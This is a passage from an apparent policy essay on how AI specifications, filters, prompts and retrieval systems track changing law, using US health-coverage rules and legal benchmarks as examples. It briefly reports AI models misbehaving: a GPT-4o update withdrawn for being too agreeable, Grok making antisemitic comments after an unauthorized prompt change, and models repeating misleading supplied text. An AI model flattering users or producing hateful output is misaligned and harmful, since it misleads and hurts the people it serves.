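Elsewhere OpenAI uses its own list of protected groups instead of the law's. The April 11 version of its specification, which left the rule on law unchanged, gives two examples about an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn (OpenAI, 2025). The model should refuse to write "No white people" but should write "No parents." The specification bases this distinction on a rule against hateful content, which lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of protected traits.

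The second ad would have been a harder case under housing law. The Fair Housing Act restricts ads that exclude families with children. The Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate, but its rulings don't bind courts in New York. OpenAI's list lets the model answer quickly, and no court order will change the answer. It also lets the model write an ad without checking whether it is legal where the user lives.

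### Root, system and the instruction to do nothing

OpenAI gives each rule an authority level, which determines who may override it. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed its top level from Platform to Root and placed it above System, which had previously been equal to it. No message can override a root-level rule. OpenAI can change a system-level rule by adding a message to the conversation, but developers and users can't. An insurer's system prompt counts as a developer message, so it ranks below both Root and System.

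OpenAI's treatment of legal limits is inconsistent. In the overview of the October 27 version of its model specification, OpenAI (2025) lists avoiding behavior that could "violate laws" among the aims of root-level rules, but further down it labels "Comply with applicable laws" as system-level. In March 2026, OpenAI described its hard rules, including those against violating laws, as "root" or "system" level, which fits both parts of the October text.

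Rules about law that keeps changing fit better at the system level than at the root level. OpenAI can apply a run-time policy (rules given to the model as text when it is used) to users in one country and withdraw it after a court ruling. A root-level statement of one country's law would apply to everyone until OpenAI revised the specification and trained a model on the new version.

The rule's wording also changed between April and October 2025. The assistant should now "operate within applicable legal constraints", including local law where OpenAI deploys a model locally. Its compliance has to be consistent with what OpenAI calls its red-line principles, a short list of commitments on safety and human rights. For example, the model should refuse to help with mass surveillance even if local law requires it.

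OpenAI tells the model to "default to inaction" if two root-level principles conflict. Inaction is usually safe when a law only forbids something, but many laws require action. For example, employer health plans generally have 72 hours to decide an urgent claim under federal benefits rules. If the software stops because its instructions conflict, the patient gets no decision and the plan misses its deadline. Similarly, an Illinois employer whose hiring assistant does nothing fails to send the notice that state law requires. Inaction can also be discriminatory if the cases where the software stops come mostly from one group of patients.

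Read strictly, though, the inaction rule seldom covers these situations. The rule on law is at system level, so a root-level rule overrides a legal duty that conflicts with it. If two laws conflict, both fall under the same system-level rule, and OpenAI doesn't rank them. In either case, the company using the model needs a fallback, such as software that sends the claim to an employee well before the deadline. The October text helps somewhat by requiring the assistant to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction.

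OpenAI's Model Spec also forbids a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so a claims assistant that detects a possible violation can point it out to the insurer but shouldn't report the insurer to HHS on its own. Each model must follow only the version of the Model Spec it was trained on (a static reference), but that version refers to the law as it changes (a dynamic reference).

| Version | Wording of the rule on law | Authority level |
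|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Don't "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity" | Listed as a rule |
| February and April 2025 | "must not engage in illegal activity" | Platform, then the top level |
| October 2025 | "operate within applicable legal constraints", including local law for local deployments | System, although the overview puts avoiding illegality under Root |

The October 2025 wording probably still stands. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, and its release notes list changes on teenagers, false premises, and the model's capabilities and limits, along with some small edits, but don't mention law or localization. This omission is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI has changed this rule before without announcing it. The February 2025 announcement didn't mention that the rule had been narrowed, and the release notes for September and October 2025 don't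 mention the new language on local law.

### Local versions and content left out for legal reasons

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) sets out a policy on adapting ChatGPT to individual countries. Localization may change language or tone, but it can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented." If ChatGPT omits information because the law requires it, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

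For example, some countries ban the publication of opinion polls just before an election. If a user there asks who is likely to win, ChatGPT could discuss past results and the main issues, then say that it has left out recent polls because election law bars publishing them. The user would know to look elsewhere, but the answer would still be less informative than one with the polls, and arguably less balanced if the polls favored one candidate.

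OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec had allowed for this problem by stating that localization "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override principles above "guideline", the lowest authority level. Objectivity ranks higher, so the exception appears to let local law override it. The same text still requires the assistant to preserve the user's ability to form an informed opinion and to disclose omissions and additions, and it doesn't let local law override the red lines.

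In February 2026, OpenAI restated the promise without the exception. The company may have decided to remove the exception, which would fit its March statement that it would never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. But the February post seems more likely to be a simplified summary, because under it ChatGPT would still omit content that the law forbids. OpenAI should say plainly whether a legally required omission may change the balance of an answer, because a government negotiating a local version and a citizen using it could easily read the two texts differently.

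A reversal can make the notice wrong. If a court suspended the ban on publishing polls, every ChatGPT response about the election would still omit them and give users a false reason for the omission until someone updated the local instructions. OpenAI therefore needs to record which law justifies each omission and check whether that law is still in force.

The policy barely applies to the insurer's chatbot after the October 2025 vacatur, because the judgment didn't require anyone to withhold information from members. The chatbot's answer should change, but it has no omission to disclose.

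OpenAI's broader promises about localization also don't bind the insurer's chatbot. They cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and OpenAI only encourages companies that build on its models to follow them. But the system-level rule on law also requires the model to disclose omissions made for legal reasons, so an insurer shouldn't be able to turn that requirement off.

### Anthropic's constitution

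Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. It relies more on the model's judgment than OpenAI's specification does, and it has no general rule to comply with applicable laws. It lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the values that Claude, Anthropic's model, should weigh when deciding whether to help with a request.

The closest equivalent to OpenAI's rule protects users from the companies that deploy Claude. Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal action against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics", whatever those companies instruct. The word "illegal" makes this a dynamic reference. If an insurer told Claude to reject every member's request for transition-related care, Claude's duty to refuse would depend partly on how courts read Section 1557 and partly on state law. Claude would have a stronger reason to refuse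 in Washington, where state law may require the coverage, than in a state with no such law.

Anthropic also lists fair and equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh, with no reference to what the law requires. So a repeal could remove the specific duty to refuse while leaving discrimination relevant to Claude's decision. The constitution doesn't explain how much weight that value should have once a practice becomes legal.

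Anthropic addresses legal change most explicitly when discussing concentrations of power. It recognizes that laws could change in ways that make abuses of power easier, and it wants Claude to support appropriate checks and balances whether or not the law requires them. Anthropic states this as a value of its own, without referring to the law or copying it, so the value would still apply if a law were repealed.

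The constitution gives Claude no procedure for working out whose law applies. Anthropic could add one in the more specific guidelines it also gives Claude, which may cover where "to draw lines on medical, legal, or psychological advice". But Anthropic hasn't made clear what sources these guidelines draw on or how they rank against each other, as the legal scholar Yuval Shany points out in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. If a guideline on insurance questions came from HHS's 2024 rule, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether Claude should still follow it after the vacatur.

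### Working out whose law applies

A system that has to follow "applicable law" must first work out which state's or country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues write that this could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. They suggest identifying the jurisdiction from real-time location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. They also warn that the answer can depend on the type of decision and on third parties.

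That warning rules out a single setting for "the user's jurisdiction", because the same person can ask a chatbot four questions in one afternoon that each depend on the law of a different place.

| Question | Place that usually matters | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Does my health plan have to cover this treatment? | The state that regulates the policy, or mainly federal law if an employer funds the plan itself | Insurer or employer |
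| Can this doctor treat me by video? | Where the patient is during the visit | Patient |
| Can this company use AI to screen my application? | Often where the job or the applicant is | Employer and applicant |
| Can this lender turn down my mortgage? | The state where the home is, plus federal law | Lender |

An account's country is easy to find and rarely changes during a conversation. A chatbot can use it to decide whether to start with US or EU law, but not whether Washington or Tennessee law applies. A billing address is more precise, though people move and travel without updating it.

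Network location comes from the internet address of the user's device. It requires no effort from the user and can detect that some users are traveling. But it can be wrong when someone uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another location, or when a phone company routes traffic through a neighboring state, as sometimes happens. For many questions, the user's location also doesn't determine which law applies. For example, a member of a Washington insurance plan doesn't come under Oregon's insurance law by opening the chatbot in a Portland hotel.

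The deployer can declare the jurisdiction in the system prompt or its own software. For insurance, this is usually the best source because the insurer knows which state regulates each policy. The insurer also knows whether an employer funds the plan itself, which most members don't know. Self-funding largely exempts a plan from state insurance law. A declaration is less reliable when a company with customers in many states writes only one prompt. The company may also benefit from declaring the state with the weakest rules, so the model shouldn't treat the declaration as proof for every kind of question.

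A chatbot should ask users for facts they know, such as where they are right now, and leave legal conclusions, such as which state's law governs their policy, to the software or a lawyer. It should ask only if the answer could change the result. A user who wants to know what a deductible is doesn't need to give a location.

### A telehealth visit across two states

A hypothetical clinic in Massachusetts uses an AI assistant to prepare prescriptions for a doctor's signature. A 15-year-old from Boston has a video appointment to renew a prescription for puberty blockers for gender dysphoria. The patient is staying with relatives in Tennessee that week, and the doctor is licensed in both states. Massachusetts does not ban this treatment for minors, but Tennessee does, under the law the Supreme Court upheld in *Skrmetti*.

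| Source of location | Location it gives | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Account address | Massachusetts | Prepare the prescription |
| Network location, through a parent's office VPN in Boston | Massachusetts | Prepare the prescription |
| Clinic's declaration in the system prompt | Massachusetts | Prepare the prescription |
| Patient's answer to "Where are you right now?" | Tennessee | Hold the prescription and alert the doctor |

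States generally treat medical care as happening where the patient is, so Tennessee's ban probably applies to this visit. Three of the four sources point to Massachusetts, and an assistant that followed the majority would prepare the prescription. The patient's answer should outweigh those three because it is the only source that directly addresses where the patient is.

Massachusetts has a "shield" law that protects clinicians there who provide care that is legal in the state, including by telehealth to patients elsewhere. The law limits how far Massachusetts will help another state punish the doctor, but it doesn't cancel Tennessee's authority over the doctor's Tennessee license. Both states therefore have a claim to regulate the same prescription. An assistant can explain both states' laws and how they conflict, but it shouldn't choose between them for the doctor.

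The assistant should also record the location with each visit, not in the patient's account. If it saved "Tennessee" as the patient's state, it might wrongly hold the next prescription after the patient had gone home to Boston, and if it never asked again, it would miss the patient's next trip.

### Testing whether a model gets the jurisdiction right

Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately AI systems determine jurisdiction. General tests of a specification aren't designed to measure this closely. For instance, the tests OpenAI released in March 2026 are meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. They might show that a model disregards the rule on law, but they wouldn't reliably measure how often it picks the wrong state.

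A simple accuracy score could also be misleading. Suppose 40 states permit a practice and ten forbid it. A model that answers "permitted" for every state would be right 80 percent of the time. A better test would pair a state that permits the practice with one that forbids it, and give credit only if both answers are right. That model would then score zero, and one that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

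Some test cases should leave out the location, to check whether the model asks for it. Others should include a distracting location, such as the doctor's office in the telehealth example, to check whether the model uses the patient's location instead. Testers could also keep the state the same and ask about the day before a court order and the day after, because a model can identify Tennessee correctly every time and still apply a version of Tennessee law that a court has since blocked.

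## How quickly an AI system's behavior can follow a change in law

A model that applies a blocked version of Tennessee law may have learned it from text written before the court ruled. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and moved its training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The added data covered May 2024, when HHS published its ban on blanket exclusions of transition-related care, but not July 3, when a court put the ban on hold. Without a web search, the updated model could have known that the ban was due to start on July 5, 2024, but not that a court had blocked it nearly seven months before the update.

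Only OpenAI could have trained the model on the missing months, but an insurer using it could have described the court order in its system prompt the same day. The table lists the parts of a system roughly from slowest to fastest to change. The times are estimates, measured from when somebody notices that the law has changed.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Steps | How to test the change | Rough time |
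|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Developer | Collect newer text, train on it, repeat the later training | Ask questions whose answers changed after the old data ended | Several months to over a year |
| Fine-tuning on a specification | Developer, or sometimes a deployer with its own copy | Revise the text, generate new examples, retrain | Score answers against the new text | Weeks to months |
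| Filter trained on labeled examples | Whoever trains the filter | Relabel examples, retrain | Compare its decisions with experts' | Days to weeks |
| Filter that takes a written policy | Whoever runs the filter | Edit the policy | Reverse a rule and see whether the decisions reverse | Hours to days |
| System prompt | Deployer | Edit the text | Rerun a fixed set of questions | Hours |
| Retrieved legal text | Deployer or its legal-data supplier | Add the new version and its dates | Ask about the days before and after the change | Hours to days |
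| Ordinary software rules | Deployer | Change a rule or a date in a table | Run sample cases through the code | Minutes to days |

### Law learned from training text

A model with year-old training data is recent enough for most legal questions. *NitiBench+* (2026) rechecked a Thai legal benchmark built on 2024 statutes and found that only 2.3 percent of its citations were outdated two years later. But such a model can still mislead someone whose question involves a law that has changed. One of the outdated citations was to the section on the age of marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act amended in 2025.

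*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German statutes that changed after November 1, 2024, when the models' training data had already ended. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because a law that took effect that January removed the requirement for a signed letter. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 24 percent. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing might have done as well. No answer from either model earned full marks for legal reasoning. Claude declined to answer 22 times, and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

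Newer training data fixes this mistake but can lead a model to apply new law to old events. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so a member asking about a claim an insurer denied in 2016 needs the 2016 law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the facts of Chinese civil cases from the transition to the country's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. The models had to pick the provisions the judge had applied, in the right version. All nine scored above 70 percent when the new code governed and below 25 percent when the older statutes did. Most of the errors came from applying the new code to old events.

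The models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Shown a provision on its own, they could tell whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute at least 88 percent of the time. They also scored above 80 percent on abstract questions about which law applies when. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. An insurer can add such a hint to its prompt today, but the hint is unlikely to solve the problem.

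A newly trained model also doesn't reach every chatbot at once. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, it kept the model available to companies through its API. An insurer that stayed with GPT-4o because its staff had already tested it would still have been using a model trained on the older data.

### Training a model to recall a policy

Fine-tuning on a specification takes less time than pretraining because the developer starts with a finished model. In older methods, the model being trained learns only from ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to also teach it the policy's text. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

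OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt and has a model reason about the policy while answering test requests. OpenAI deletes the system prompt before using these answers for training. The model is therefore trained on reasoning that cites a policy it has not been given, and it learns to recall the policy itself. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policy scores the answers, and the training favors high-scoring answers.

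OpenAI reported that o1, the first of these models, balanced refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. The method doesn't need people to write or label answers, so a developer can generate new training examples soon after revising a policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a follow-up from April 2026, notes that the reasoning can come from a different model than the one being trained. It also describes policies sorted by type of request, which would let a developer regenerate examples for only one category.

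But the model keeps recalling the old policy until the developer retrains it. If a specification had included HHS's ban on blanket exclusions, a model trained this way might have cited the ban in its reasoning for months after the court suspended it, even in conversations where the rule never came up.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it usually writes its Model Spec to describe behavior "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", and that training may lag behind updates to the text. The range is an aim for the whole document, so it doesn't measure how long any one change takes. OpenAI also updates the document irregularly. Its release notes list updates on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and then none until August 18, 2026. A legal change that missed the December update could have taken eight months to get into the text, unless OpenAI had made a special revision.

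Undoing a change to a model can be much quicker. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it on April 29 because the model had become too agreeable. In June it rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week. If a court blocks a new rule, a developer could in principle restore the model from before the rule. That would also undo every other improvement made since, so it makes sense only in the first days or weeks after the change.

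Repeated reversals raise a harder problem, because training on new material can damage what a model learned earlier. *BabelSafe* (2026) is only partly reassuring. It trained a safety filter on one set of rules and then on a second, and the filter did equally well on both, with a score of 0.97 out of 1 on simple queries. But the second set added rules without reversing the first, and the filter was given the relevant rules during the test. None of the training studies described here trained a model to state a rule, then its repeal, then its return, so they don't show whether the third version would be as reliable as the first.

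LexTempus, an earlier system that Prior and colleagues describe, might avoid the problem. It leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on for each legal period, and software then picks the add-on that fits the question. If a new rule exactly restored an old one, a developer could switch back to the old add-on, but HHS's 2024 rule, for example, differed from its 2016 rule.

### How closely models follow their specifications

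A model won't always follow the right text, even after retraining on it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the specifications of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It split each specification into statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each statement. For the main measure, a developer's own model answered the prompts and then judged whether its answers complied. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every answer complied.

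These figures don't measure how often the models err in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers. The judges were also sometimes too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's text called for generic advice and a disclaimer. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because the researchers used a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan says in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it's unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

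OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
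| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The models that reason before answering generally did better than the faster ones released around the same time, which fits OpenAI's claims for deliberative alignment, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Part of GPT-4o's low score is update lag, because Guo and Wolfe graded it against a specification that OpenAI had revised since training it. The test can't separate that part from ordinary mistakes. It also averages fewer than three prompts per clause, far too few to show whether a model has caught up with a particular court order. A developer that changes how its model treats a legal question needs a separate set of prompts on that question, run before and after retraining to see what changed.

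### Filters that take a written policy

An insurer might add a filter that blocks any message promising a member coverage that the plan doesn't provide. A conventional filter learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled as acceptable or not. It never receives the policy behind the labels, so when the policy changes, somebody has to relabel examples and train the filter again.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that check content against a written policy supplied by the user and return a label with their reasoning, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Because the policy is supplied at run time, an insurer can change the rule by editing a document. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The company says it can update the tool's policies in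 production faster than it could retrain a conventional filter.

Deliberative alignment and gpt-oss-safeguard both have a model reason about written rules, but only gpt-oss-safeguard is given the current rules with each message. If a court voids a rule at noon, an insurer can delete it from the filter's policy by one o'clock. Processing the policy every time takes extra computing. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of all computing in some of its recent launches. Deliberative alignment also shapes the chatbot's own answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard labels content, and OpenAI advises against using it as a chatbot.

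OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to judge each item correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3 percent of items and the smaller one for 43.6 percent. Safety Reasoner scored higher, at 52.2 percent, and the model from which OpenAI built the larger model scored lower, at 32.5 percent.

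That standard is demanding because a filter that judged each of five unrelated policies correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. On a public set of moderation examples, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9 percent, which combines the share of flagged items that deserved flagging with the share of bad items that the filter caught. OpenAI found that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models. For a rule that rarely changes, an insurer may prefer the conventional filter.

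Several newer filters also accept written policies, and their developers have begun to test what happens when a rule reverses. *SingGuard* (2026) tests policies that ban something the filter would normally allow and policies that allow something it would normally block. The most accurate version of SingGuard was right on 72 percent of newly allowed content but only 57 percent of newly banned content. A general-purpose model got 38 percent of the newly banned content right. So even a filter built to follow the current policy often applies what it learned in training instead. *LPG* (2026) uses a similar test, with an average of nearly 14 rules per example and as many as 91.

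Long policies seem to be less of an obstacle than reversals. In September, *AdaGuard* (2026) reported 88.4 percent accuracy for a filter with policies of 51 to 100 rules. In 77.2 percent of cases, the filter identified exactly which rules an item had broken. A different filter from October, also called *AdaGuard* (2026), uses the same kind of run-time policy as gpt-oss-safeguard. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) raised a general model's average F1 on changing policies from 20.6 to 76.9 percent by training it to apply whatever policy it received.

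A company that already has a conventional filter may not need to replace it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a small add-on that leaves the filter unchanged. It uses the filter's internal calculations to estimate when a decision would break the company's policy, and corrects the likely errors. In their best case, it caught 81 percent of the unsafe content the filter had missed. Someone still has to train the add-on to follow the company's policy.

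### Changing the system prompt

System prompts are quick to edit, and developers use them for their own products too. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by updating its system prompt. An insurer could use its prompt to tell its chatbot that a court has voided the ban on blanket exclusions, and that members should check their plan booklets. Chan argues that the companies deploying a model have more incentive and expertise than its developer to specify how it should handle certain legal questions.

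One person can change a system prompt in minutes and can make a mistake just as quickly. According to Chan, an unauthorized change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. Mistakes in other settings that are quick to change can go unnoticed. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at two settings and unintentionally shortened it at a third, which it corrected 25 days later, on February 4. An insurer should require a second person to approve changes to the prompt, and should test the system on some unrelated questions as well as the one the change was meant to affect.

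The model may also answer from its training instead of the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarizes research on what models do when supplied text contradicts what they learned in training. In a 2021 study that altered passages by swapping in different names, models kept the memorized answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent, coherent passages, models followed the supplied text 96 percent of the time. So a prompt that includes the court, the date and an explanation of what changed will probably work better than the bare statement "plans may exclude this care".

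Models can also follow supplied text too readily. The same review cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 percent to 33.7 percent when it was given plausible text contradicting that knowledge. If an insurer's prompt misstates the law, the chatbot will probably repeat the error even if its training data stated the law correctly.

### Retrieving the law as of a date

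A prompt has room for a few legal changes, but an insurer that operates in many states needs a collection of legal texts that the chatbot can search. The collection has to keep old versions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) treats it as a basic requirement that the system, given a provision and a date, return the text in force on that date or report that none was.

Ordinary search tools are poor at finding the version of a law that applied at a given time, because they look for passages that resemble the question, and two versions may differ by a single number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) uses the French corporate tax rate as an example. The rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018 and has been 25 percent since 2022, and the two rates appear in different versions of the same article. A search tool that holds only the current text will give 25 percent to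 somebody asking about 2018.

One study assembled 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, with the dates on which each applied, and tested eleven models on 209 questions about the law on particular dates. Answering from memory, the models were fully correct 3.0 percent of the time on average. The average was 2.7 percent when they could search current law, and 98.3 percent when the search took dates into account.

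The contrast exaggerates how often ordinary systems fail, because the test left out every question that any of the models could answer from memory and nearly all those whose answers still appeared in the current law. The 98.3 percent figure is more useful because it shows that current models rarely misread a tax rate once a system has the right version of the law.

Legal reasoning is harder than finding a rate. Prior and colleagues built a system that identifies the date in a question, discards every version of the law that wasn't in force then, and searches the rest. With this system, models reached the correct outcome on 83 to 87 percent of questions about recent amendments. With ordinary web search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached only 47 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 63 percent. Web search did noticeably worse on older law, probably because search engines favor new pages. Even when given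 the right version of the law, the models earned full marks for reasoning on only about half the questions.

US regulations add a difficulty that these tests mostly avoid. In the French and German collections, a change in the law produces a new version of the text with a new start date. When a court vacated parts of HHS's 2024 rule, the text got no new version, so searching the Code of Federal Regulations by date would still return the voided words as current law. The insurer needs a second source for court orders, such as the status records described earlier, and someone has to read the opinions to keep that source up to date.

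Having a model do that reading is risky. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 cases in which the US Supreme Court overruled its own precedents. They gave each model the full opinion and asked which decisions the opinion overruled. GPT-5 was right 71 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73 percent. When they named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 scored 75 percent and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. Gemini fell to 42 percent, mostly because it answered "unknown".

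Newer models would probably do better, and GPT-5 reached 82 percent on the first task for cases since 1954. But these were the easy cases, in which the Court explicitly said it was overruling an earlier decision. An order that vacates a provision only "to the extent" that it covers gender identity takes more careful reading, so a lawyer should check what the model extracts.

Standard legal benchmarks would miss many of these errors. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) points out that existing tests typically treat the applicable law as already identified and stable. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a product can distinguish a current rule from a repealed one.

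### Ordinary software and gaps in the record

Ordinary code can apply a rule without any model. An insurer might record each provision's status in a table and have the chatbot's software check it before the chatbot answers. If a change is announced in advance, staff can enter its effective date early. The repeal of the federal model-card requirement takes effect on December 28, 2026, so a table updated today could switch at midnight on that date with no lag.

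Code applies errors consistently, so a wrong date gives every affected claim the wrong result until somebody notices. A missing entry is harder to spot, because a table with no record of a court order will still list the provision as current.

A second AI model that checks the answers might catch what the table misses. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using technical standards for the internet, which replace one another much as regulations do. They gave four models an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. They sometimes added a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the standards, they had removed the replacement from that record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

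| Model | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

With a complete record, a simple lookup identified every replaced standard, and the models did about as well. With a faulty record, the lookup missed all 24, and the models usually missed them too, although they had the evidence to do better. After a warning that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma identified most of the standards it had missed. The warning also led models to again wrongly flag standards as replaced when a newer document had only updated them.

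An insurer that uses a model as a checker should therefore give it the court orders and the regulation, and tell it that the insurer's own table may be incomplete. False alarms will take some staff time, but for questions about coverage that is usually better than missing a voided rule.

### How much of the time would a system be out of date?

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

share of time out of date ≈ number of changes × update lag ÷ period

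Suppose a legal rule changes eight times in 120 months. If a system takes six months to catch up each time, it is out of date for 8 × 6 = 48 months, or 40 percent of the period. With a lag of one week, the share falls to about 1.5 percent.

The formula assumes that the system starts out correct, that every change makes its information outdated, that the lag is always the same, and that each update is finished before the next change arrives. The last assumption often fails when law swings back and forth. The health care history has ten status changes in ten years, so the formula gives 50 percent at a six-month lag. But some of those changes came days apart, so their lags overlap. Counting the actual days from July 18, 2016, when the first rule took effect, to July 18, 2026 gives a lower figure.

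| Update lag | Eight changes, by the formula | Ten changes, by the formula | Ten changes, on their actual dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Six months | 40% | 50% | 39% |
| Twelve months | 80% | 100% | 61% |

An out-of-date system can still give a correct answer. When the Texas court vacated the 2016 provisions in October 2019, it had already barred HHS from enforcing them for almost three years, so an old answer about HHS's enforcement would still have been right. The percentages are therefore closer to an upper limit on wrong answers than a forecast.

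A developer that prepared during the roughly two months between each HHS rule's publication and its effective date would have cut the 39 percent only to about 38, because court orders arrived within days of the second and third rules.

Noticing the change quickly matters more. An insurer that waited 223 days for HHS's official notice of the October 2025 judgment, and then took a week to update its prompt, would have lagged the judgment by 230 days, longer than the six months assumed for retraining a model. An insurer can come close to the one-week figure only if someone follows the court dockets as well as the Federal Register.

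When an update takes a long time, the law can also change again before the update is released. A developer that began a six-month retraining when the 2016 rule took effect would have released its model on January 18, 2017. The model would have described the rule's gender-identity provisions as newly enforceable, even though a court had, 18 days earlier, barred HHS from enforcing them.

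## Answering, refusing and acting while the law is unsettled

In late 2020, a lawyer could cite a court order for each reading of HHS's rule. Fully current information would have shown a chatbot that the law was in dispute, but not how to respond. The right response depends on whether a person wants the law explained, wants help with an act that may be illegal, or has delegated the act to the system.

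### Explaining, helping and acting

Suppose a company's benefits manager is considering excluding all transition-related care from the employee health plan in December 2026. The manager can ask an AI system whether this is legal, ask it to draft the plan change, or have it enter the exclusion in the claims software and deny claims for that care.

Legal doubt is easiest to handle when the system is explaining the law, because it can truthfully say that courts disagree. Describing a disputed rule rarely violates it, so the doubt gives the system almost no reason to refuse. Refusing would also leave employees who ask about the rule uninformed. The main danger is that the system confidently gives a wrong answer.

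When the manager asks for a draft, the legal doubt matters more, because the system is contributing to something that may be illegal. But the manager still decides whether to adopt the exclusion, and the company is responsible for it. People are generally free to act on a reasonable reading of unsettled law, and courts often settle a question only because someone has acted on one. Similarly, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but allow them to help a client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means. So an AI system should usually write the draft and mention the legal risk, as OpenAI's February 2025 rule already allowed. The system has more reason to hold back if the act could seriously harm people who have no say in it.

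Claims software has to pay a claim, deny it or leave it pending, even when courts disagree about the law. If nobody reviews its decisions, a misreading of the law can affect a patient before anyone catches it. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "critical lower bound" for AI systems that complements other approaches to safety and ethics. That idea fits actions best, because a model that also applied it to explanations might refuse to discuss conduct that it could lawfully describe.

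### What a good explanation contains

A good explanation of unsettled law gives the date, the jurisdiction, the status of each authority it relies on, the point in dispute, and any fact that would change the answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that citing a genuine source isn't enough. In their example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A federal rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but its next part gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cited the 30-day rule would pass a check for invented citations and still be wrong.

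The same thing can happen with health coverage. Suppose somebody in Seattle asks a general-purpose chatbot on December 5, 2026 whether a health plan can exclude all care related to gender transition. This would be a bad reply:

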